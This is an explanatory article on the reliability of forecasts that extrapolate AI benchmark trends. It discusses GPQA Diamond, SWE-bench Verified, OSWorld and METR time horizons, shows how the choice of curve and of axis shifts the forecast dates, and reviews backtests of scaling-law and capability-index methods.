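# How reliable are forecasts made by extrapolating AI benchmark trends?

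## What is being extrapolated when a benchmark trend is projected forward?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers run each new model on many of the same benchmarks as the last one, so the scores form a record of progress. A forecaster can fit a curve to these scores and extend it to estimate when some model should reach a given score. Forecasters have used this method to estimate when AI will match doctoral-level scientists on technical questions and finish a week-long software project without help.

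Several kinds of organisation track or forecast AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, says it tracks trends because most information about AI would otherwise stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers and journalists get a late and partial view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, extrapolates the trend in the length of software tasks those agents can complete. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models when AI could automate AI research, and a METR researcher has published a simpler version of that model (METR, 2026). On platforms such as Metaculus, large numbers of people post probabilities for future events. AI developers also have safety reasons to forecast. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes forecasting coding ability as an important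 part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

### How a score comes about

GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used benchmarks, consists of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. Most forecasts extend the frontier or something close to it. The frontier is the best score reached by any model released up to a given date, so a weak new model cannot lower it, but one lucky run can raise it.

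A score depends on the tester as well as the model. The tester writes the prompt around each question, sets how random the model's output is, and writes the program that extracts and marks the answer. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one open model on GPQA Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could account for that spread. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *p* is the true success rate. For GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and a success rate of 77%, it is 3 percentage points.

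The effects are larger on tests where the model has to act and not just answer. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real bugs in open-source software. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands) changed results on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold is part of the elicitation, which is everything a tester uses to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, software and computing budget. Elicitation can distort a trend even on a simple test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs of the same model. A chart that mixes developers' figures with independent ones can therefore show a gain of ten percentage points when the models haven't improved.

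Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. Guessing on GPQA Diamond earns 25%, though a few models do worse. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs because it failed to put its answers in the required format. The ceiling is 100% only if every question is sound. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material faults in 59.4%. In most of these cases, the tests rejected correct fixes or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore faulty. A model working only from the information it was given would probably stall at around 84%, so a forecast of scores approaching 100% would have been too high.

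Scores near either end of a benchmark's scale are a poor guide to which model is better, because models of widely different ability get almost the same score, as Epoch AI points out. At the top end, this is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one where the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. It rates saturation as high or very high on 29 of 60 language benchmarks. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models pass the human score, since they can all be above it and still differ measurably from one another. GPQA Diamond is saturated on any definition. Its first- and third-placed models are one percentage point apart, which is two questions, and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page and no longer runs the test on new models.

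### Five choices behind one date

To project a benchmark trend forward, a forecaster has to choose what to measure, what to put on the horizontal axis, which models to include, what curve to fit and which threshold the curve has to reach. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a March 2026 projection from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, states all five choices, so it is a good example to examine.

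The lab used a capability index, which is one number per model estimated from scores on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lab excluded 8 of its 38 benchmarks, those that people find easy but AI has historically struggled with. With those eight included, the average human came out as more capable than the domain expert because the data were patchy. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests that are hard for AI, and experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

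The lab put the release date on the horizontal axis. The main alternative is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used compute for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. It estimated that models could pass the human level, set at 80%, at around 6×10²⁵ operations, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5×10²⁶. To convert these amounts into dates, a forecaster also has to predict how fast compute will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives a rate of roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, compute would take 14 to 18 months to grow from the first amount to the second.

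As for which models count, the lab kept the top three at any given time, which makes its trend less jumpy than a frontier of single record-holders. It then fitted a straight line. (On a raw percentage score, which cannot go above 100%, forecasters more often use an S-shaped curve.)

The threshold remained, and here the lab worked out several answers from the same line:

| Human group | Who is in it | Capability score | When the line crosses it |
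|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Elite performers, such as olympiad medallists | 4.53 | October 2027 |

The first and last dates are nearly five years apart, even though the models, the data and the curve are the same. The line rises by about 0.8 points a year, so misplacing a human group by 0.4 points moves its date by six months. Errors of that size would not be surprising, because most of the groups are placed using only two to four scores. The lab's list of technical baselines has just two for top performers: 90% by a leading player on GeoBench, which tests the ability to locate photographs on a map, and 90% by a three-time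 International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of competition problems.

### Which experts, and with how much time?

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The figure for "human expert level" can vary even within one benchmark, and GPQA Diamond has at least three. Artificial Analysis gives 65%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 69.7%, from PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI, and 81.2%, from people who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields.

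Much of the disagreement comes from how the benchmark was built. The 65% is for a wider pool of GPQA questions. The Diamond set keeps only the questions from that pool that the expert checkers got right and most of the non-expert checkers got wrong, which raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'. Skilled non-experts, who had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, scored 34% on the wider pool but 21.9% on the Diamond set, which is worse than guessing. Because of how the questions were selected, the 21.9% is not a measure of what an educated outsider can do.

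The time and tools people are given matter just as much. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) set the bar at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours and had been told to score as high as they could in eight. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the bar. The human figure of 35% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access. Two reporting standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), now call for evaluators to disclose how the human test differed from the AI test. Older baselines often lack those details, so a forecaster who uses one may not know how the two tests differed.

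### Checking a forecast and stating its uncertainty

The surest way to test a forecast is to wait for its date to arrive, but a backtest is faster. In a backtest, the forecaster fits the method to data up to some past point and compares its predictions with the later data. Epoch AI did this in its 2023 study with 36 model sizes from 11 model families, holding out the models with the most compute. Predictions for ten times as much compute missed the overall benchmark score by 6 percentage points on average, and individual tasks were much less predictable. Backtests somewhat overstate a method's accuracy, because the person who chose the curve usually already knows the later results.

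A careful forecast also includes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. The interval has to account for error in the fitted line, the scatter of individual models around it, and the chance that the line is the wrong shape. Forecasters in every field tend to make these intervals too narrow. Free Range Statistics' *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which 95% prediction intervals contained the true value only 71% to 87% of the time. The policy lab gave a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for its top-performer date, but acknowledged that this left out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. Including that uncertainty would make the interval much wider, because the lab based the placement on two scores.

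### Three claims that travel together

Even a correct extrapolation predicts only that some model will get a certain score on a certain test by a certain date. Saying that models will have the ability the benchmark is named after is a further claim, and saying that the world will change as a result is another.

A benchmark score can be a poor guide to ability because a test covers only a small part of what it stands for. One chemistry benchmark, for example, might test predictions from chemical models, and another might test knowledge of lab safety (Aspen Digital, 2025). Scores can also mislead because developers train towards the test. Epoch AI calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where scores climb while the underlying ability lags. METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months need collaboration, so METR (2026) leaves open whether an AI with a three-year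 time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and its measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity is a poor guide to the delay with AI, but the stages are still distinct. One reader of the policy lab's post objected that its claims could not be true in any ordinary sense, since average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that it had compared accuracy on closed-ended test questions. Its line supports no broader claim than that.

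### The case for starting from the task instead

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but argues that forecasters should work out the difficulty of tasks AI cannot do at all from first principles. If every model scores at the floor of a benchmark, extrapolating that flat trend puts success decades or centuries away. Erdil gives historical examples that count against extrapolation. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

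Erdil treats the human brain as proof that a system with its resources can do what humans do. He estimates that the brain runs on about 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs about 10²⁴ operations to learn for thirty years, from no more data than one person meets in a lifetime. AI developers can already match those quantities on most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that its search took less than 10⁴⁵ operations. Humanity has so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any factor-of-ten step between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵. If the cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the roughly fifteen remaining steps, which gives about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. He halves this to allow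 for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The weak point is the upper limit of 10⁴⁵, which bounds what evolution could have used, because nobody knows what it did use. If the bound were 10³⁶ and the starting point 10³⁰, the same arithmetic would give 50% before any discount. Sarma and colleagues similarly criticize brain-based forecasts in general because modest changes in the assumptions move the answer by decades. The method can show that a capability may arrive without a preceding trend, but it can't be used to predict the year in which a particular score will be reached.

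The extrapolators' own evidence, though, supports Erdil's main point. In Epoch AI's 2023 backtests, extrapolation worked only where models had already made some progress on a benchmark, and data from poorly performing models gave little warning of a steep rise. Forecasting persuasion is closer to the kind of problem Erdil describes than to forecasting GPQA scores, because there is hardly any series of comparable persuasion scores to extend.

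## How much does the choice of curve change the forecast?

Even when a benchmark has a series of scores, a forecaster has to choose the shape of the curve. Several shapes often fit the past scores about equally well but give dates months or years apart for reaching the same future score. Each shape is based on a different assumption about how progress works, and the past scores rarely confirm or refute that assumption.

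### Four curves and what they assume

In the formulas below, *s* is the score, *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers that the forecaster adjusts until the curve fits.

The simplest choice is a straight line, *s* = *a* + *bt*, which implies that models gain the same number of points every year. The formula doesn't cap scores at 100%.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and has the formula *s* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a*+*bt*)), where *s* is the score and *t* is time. This rearranges to ln(*s*/(1−*s*)) = *a* + *bt*. The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, so the curve becomes a straight line when scores are converted to logits. A forecaster who uses this curve assumes that the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Raising a score from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, so progress looks fast in the middle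 of the curve and slow near the top. The formula has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, but a forecaster can set others, such as a floor of 25% for a test with four answer options.

People also reason from the S-shape without using a formula. In a 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed, some participants expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate quickly because the best score, 72%, was on the "steep part of the s-curve". But a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. At 72% it rises at about four-fifths of its maximum rate, and at 88%, the survey's median forecast, at about two-fifths. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

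An exponential curve, *s* = e^(*a*+*bt*), is a straight line when *s* is plotted on a logarithmic scale. It grows by the same factor every year and has no ceiling, so it is a poor choice for extrapolating percentages far ahead, but a natural one for METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

A hyperbola, *s* = *c*/(*T*−*t*), grows even faster. The value doubles each time the time left until the date *T* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the value becomes infinite at *T*. An infinite percentage is meaningless, but an infinite time horizon would mean that a model succeeds at tasks of any length.

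### One pair of OSWorld scores, four dates

OSWorld tests whether models can operate a computer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, put together 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications, and a program checks the state of the machine at the end. People completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model of the time 12.24%. The best score was 24.5% at the end of 2024 and 72.6% at the end of 2025. All four curves can pass exactly through those two scores:

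| Curve | What stays the same each year | When it reaches 95% | Value at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | The fall in 1/*s* | Mid-February 2026 | None: infinite in July 2026 |
| Exponential | Score grows 2.96-fold | End of March 2026 | 215% |
| Straight line | Score gains 48.1 points | Mid-June 2026 | 121% |
| Logistic | Odds grow 8.2-fold | Early December 2026 | 95.6% |

The straight line reaches 95% in (95 − 72.6)/48.1, or 0.47, years after the end of 2025. For the logistic curve, the two scores are −1.13 and 0.97 in logits, so the slope is 2.10 logits a year. The curve reaches 95% (2.94 logits) 0.94 years after the end of 2025, and 99% (4.60 logits) after about 1.7 years, in September 2027. By then, the straight line would have been above 100% for more than a year.

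With only two scores and two adjustable numbers in each formula, every curve fits perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer any of them. The scores from 2026 do. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists these records among others:

| Date in 2026 | Best verified score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 74.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
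| 20 April | 80.4% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| 21 May | 83.6% | 91.2% | 85.6% |
| 25 July | 90.2% | 99.7% | 89.7% |

The straight line's forecasts were too high every time, and the error grew from 5.5 points to 9.5. The logistic curve's forecasts started 4 points too high but were within a point by July. The straight line predicted a score of 95% by mid-June, but no score had reached that by then, or by 11 October, when Steel.dev last updated its *OSWorld* page. That page tracks mostly scores that developers report themselves, and its highest is 86.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. If July's 90.2% was still the record in October, the logistic curve's forecast of 93.1% was about 3 points too high.

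This is a fair success for the logistic curve, but the two starting scores are not entirely reliable. Epoch AI first recorded the end-of-2025 score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. With the uncorrected figure, the logistic curve reaches 95% in April 2027, four months later than with the corrected one. The 72.6% also came from a system that makes ten attempts at each task and picks one. The same system averaged 66.0% with a single attempt, so a forecaster who allowed only single attempts would also have forecast the later date.

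The benchmark also changed between the two scores. In July 2025 the makers replaced it with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixes for about 300 reported problems, such as websites that had changed their layout and scoring programs that rejected correct solutions. Most of the changes were to the scoring. Epoch AI warns that corrections like these can make models seem to have improved more than they have, and notes that the makers later changed another 10% of the task instructions. The effect was probably small in this case, since OpenAI's computer-use model scored 32.6% on the original version and 31.3% on the corrected one, with the same limit of 50 steps per task.

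A forecaster could avoid the problem by using only scores from the corrected version. These rose from 60.8% in early August 2025 to 72.6% in December, a slope of 1.5 logits a year. At that rate, scores would reach 95% in late March 2027. But the corrected scores give a worse forecast for July 2026, 87% instead of 90.2%, perhaps because four months is a short time for estimating a slope.

Changes in elicitation have also affected OSWorld scores. After fixing a bug in its zoom tool and letting models write more per turn, Anthropic found that it had been underreporting Claude Mythos Preview's performance. The model's score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, according to Steel.dev. At a rate of 2.10 logits a year, that increase equals ten weeks of progress, although the model itself had not changed.

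In June 2026 XLANG Lab, which makes OSWorld, released OSWorld 2.0, whose scores are not comparable with those on the original. It consists of 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with credit for partly finished work. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on this version, also with partial credit. The record on the original version at the end of 2025 happened to be 72.6% too, so a chart that joined the two versions would show no progress between those scores.

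### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

The logistic forecast for OSWorld depended on a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the real ceiling may be lower. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95% passes through the same two scores but never reaches 95%. It gives 87.4% for 25 July and 90.1% for 11 October. The July record fits the 100% ceiling better, but if that record still stood on 11 October, the 95% ceiling fits better for that date. Even at scores around 90%, the data hardly distinguish a curve that reaches 95% in early December from one that never does.

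The floor matters much less. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. A model that called every task impossible would therefore score about 8%. Setting the floor at 8% brings the 95% date forward by only five weeks.

A percentage can't go above 100%, but a quantity like the time horizon has no known ceiling, and its ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. A logistic curve with ceiling *L* and midpoint *t*₀ has the formula *L*/(1 + e^−*k*(*t*−*t*₀)). Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*). A forecaster can therefore use early data to estimate the growth rate *k* and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but not *L* and *t*₀ separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the midpoint came one doubling time later, the early part of the curve would look almost the same.

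The ceiling of a fitted logistic curve is sensitive to the measurements. Suppose a quantity measures 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and *z* in the third. If *z* is between 2 and 4, exactly one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is 4/(4−*z*).

| Third measurement | Where the curve levels off |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 |
| 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 400 |
| 4.0 | Never: it is an exponential |
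| 4.1 | Never: it becomes infinite about 5½ years after the first measurement |

An error of 2.5% in the third measurement can change the forecast from endless exponential growth to a plateau at 40, or to a curve that becomes infinite within a few years. More data points help, but only slowly if they all come from the early part of the curve. At its midpoint, a logistic curve has half the value of the exponential it resembled at the start. If the exponential doubles every seven months, the logistic curve is only seven months behind it when already halfway to its ceiling.

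### Has METR's trend already begun to bend?

This problem is central to a dispute over METR's time horizons. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line explains 98% of the variation. METR also considered a logistic curve, but found that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, would be far in the future.

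Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They stress that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible, but they argue that a plateau is about as well supported.

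Ge and colleagues' main numerical evidence is the average squared error, which is 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is weaker than it looks. The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, and both errors come from the same 15 models used for the fitting, so they don't show how well either curve predicts new models. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a 10% miss as equally serious for a weak model and a strong one, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself and then scored both curves that way. On that measure, a 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes counts more than twice as much as estimating a one-minute horizon as ten minutes. The last few models therefore dominate the result, and a curve tuned to them will score better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that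 the comparison isn't fair.

Another result in the paper confirms that these errors are weak evidence about the right shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with separate exponentials for basic ability and for reasoning. With the reasoning part set to zero, this model is the same as METR's exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Yet its error is 2,875, more than eight times METR's, probably because they fitted it to success rates on individual tasks but scored it on horizons.

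Ge and colleagues explain why growth might level off by treating an AI model's ability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. While all the technologies are young, their growth rates add up and the product grows exponentially. As each one matures, it stops contributing to growth, and the total slows down unless a new technology arrives. Ge and colleagues identify two technologies. One is the base model, whose inflection point they put in November 2024. The other is training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and whose inflection point they put in June 2026. They acknowledge that their forecast is bound to plateau because it includes only these two. Whether growth actually levels off therefore depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning comes, which can't be determined from a curve fitted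 to past horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, small differences in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes". The two inflection points illustrate this, since one is far in the future and the other already past, even though the fits used largely the same models. In METR's comparison on models up to March 2025, the exponential did fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But if the early data can't locate a plateau, they can't show that it is far away either, which is a reason to be less confident in the exponential too. An R² of 0.98 doesn't change this, because it mostly reflects the huge growth since GPT-2 and would barely fall if growth had begun to slow in the last few points.

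Later measurements are much stronger evidence against the simple logistic curve than any argument about fit. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling of the fitted curve must be below about five hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That warning would probably have been unnecessary if horizons had levelled off below five hours. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then, so the scales aren't identical, but that change probably can't explain a gap of more than threefold.

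The two-technology model stayed plausible for longer because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levels off. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives six to seven hours in July 2026. If Mythos Preview's horizon was anywhere near 16 hours in May, both forecasts were too low. Ge and colleagues were wrong about the plateau, at least on the dates they gave, but horizons also seem to have grown faster than METR's original trend.

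### Can the age of a trend tell us when it will end?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the paper as its main example of a common mistake. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, including the logistic.) Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to treating this as a reason to expect flattening now. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. On the chart he reproduces for the METR data, the first model released after the paper already lies above the paper's curve.

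An expert could have worked out when some trends would stop. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues have the same pattern of stacked S-curves in mind. Alexander advises modelling the process that way where possible, which for AI means forecasting things like data-centre construction and improvements in algorithms.

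For someone who has no such model, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we have no grounds to think we are seeing the trend at any special point in its life. If every point is equally likely, a trend of age *A* has a probability of *A*/(*A*+*x*) of lasting at least another *x* years. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts less than two more years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median is another seven years. (He calls seven years the average, but under this formula the average is infinite.)

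The rule is a useful reply to anyone who is sure that a plateau is imminent, but its forecast is very vague. For a seven-year-old trend, the middle 90% of the probability for its remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years. Alexander himself wonders what the underlying distribution could mean for AI.

The rule's weak point is the choice of starting date. Counting from the start of scaling, seven years ago, gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. If the trend that matters is the training of models to reason, which was about 1.8 years old in mid-2026, the chance is 53%. Choosing between these figures requires a view on whether recent progress is one long trend or a series of separate advances, and Ge and colleagues disagree with METR on this. The rule also assumes that we are at no special point in the trend, which is doubtful because people tend to ask how long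 growth can last when they already see signs of strain, such as the cost of the next data centre. Finally, the rule gives only the odds that the trend will change, and that change could be a speed-up as well as a slowdown.

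## Is it better to forecast from compute or from a combined capability score than from the date?

A 2026 model outscores a 2024 one because its developer used more computing power, better training methods and better data. The release date is only a proxy for these factors, so some forecasters extrapolate from training compute instead. Others combine many benchmarks into one capability score, extend the trend in that score, and convert the result into a forecast for a particular benchmark.

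The date's advantage is that everyone knows it for past and future models. Compute is closer to a cause of capability, so a forecaster can use it to ask what would happen if budgets stopped growing. But developers often keep it secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed models. A combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. If a model's scores on 16 benchmarks each have an independent error of 4 points, their average has an error of only 1 point. Averaging does not reduce errors that push every score the same way, such as those from poor elicitation.

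### What compute can predict

The best-known early test of compute as an axis is the 2023 study by Epoch AI, which covered models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It started from a scaling law, a formula for a model's loss (its error when predicting the next piece of text):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* are. A small model trained on a huge amount of text can match the loss of a larger one but uses more compute than necessary. Epoch AI therefore calculated each model's "scaled compute", the least compute that could have produced its loss. It then fitted S-curves relating scaled compute to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

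Epoch AI's error on the benchmark as a whole averaged 6 points and grew gradually as it extrapolated further ahead. On individual tasks, more than half the predictions had errors below 10%, but some were far worse, especially on multiple-choice tasks. An average is easier to predict because sudden jumps on different tasks come at different scales, so averaging partly smooths them out.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. This standard is strict, since a sudden S-shaped jump counts as a failure even if an S-curve describes it well afterwards, but a forecast made before the jump would still have missed it. The details of the test also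 mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had more answer choices.

Researchers at Apple got better results by controlling the training themselves. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments and fitted the formula −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for guessing) and *C* is compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*, accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84% and then 92% with successive tenfold increases. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points,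 on school mathematics problems.

They also tried the older method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors were about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. On one science benchmark, the two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct curves but predicted the larger models less accurately.

Even a direct formula may not suit every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from many earlier training runs how to extend accuracy curves, without a fixed formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws.

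These successes are most useful to a developer planning its own next model. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants or agents. An outsider predicting when a model will set a new record on SWE-bench Verified has to compare models from different companies, whose training recipes differ and whose compute is mostly unknown.

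### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared forecasts from release date with forecasts from compute, using data available to outsiders. They tested six methods: from each starting point, they predicted benchmark scores either in one step, with an S-curve, or in two steps, by first predicting one of two measures of general capability.

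One measure was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% of it in earlier work. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins:

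P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time. Ratings have no ceiling, so they don't saturate, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

For the two-step methods, Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line from date or compute to the capability measure, using only frontier models. They then fitted an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score, using all models, because weak models also provide data on how scores relate to capability.

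For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
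|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The date did slightly worse than compute in one-step forecasts but better in two-step forecasts. These differences are uncertain because few models were at the frontier, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The backtest therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

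A separate test predicted each new model's benchmark scores from its actual compute, release date, Elo or PC-1, and included models behind the frontier. The date was now clearly the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points, against 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1. Strong and weak models come out in the same month, so the release date alone is a poor guide to how well a new model will score. It is more useful for predicting the scores of the best model available at a given time.

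The middle step helped here, probably because PC-1 and Elo bring in evidence from other benchmarks or from thousands of human votes. It hurt in Apple's experiments, where the models shared a training recipe and their compute was known exactly, so predicting loss first mostly added another source of error.

### The forecasts for early 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. PC-1 had done slightly better, but they chose Elo because nearly every frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. They forecast three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench.

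They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used 17 models that they tested with one simple scaffold, and the high forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches the human experts, they had only METR's scores for eight models.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
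|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was 6 points too high. The forecast implied a rise from 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 87% in about a year. At that pace, measured in logits, the 6-point error is about four months of progress. The forecast was respectable for one made eleven months ahead, but the median participant in the survey Epoch AI analysed did about as well, with 88%.

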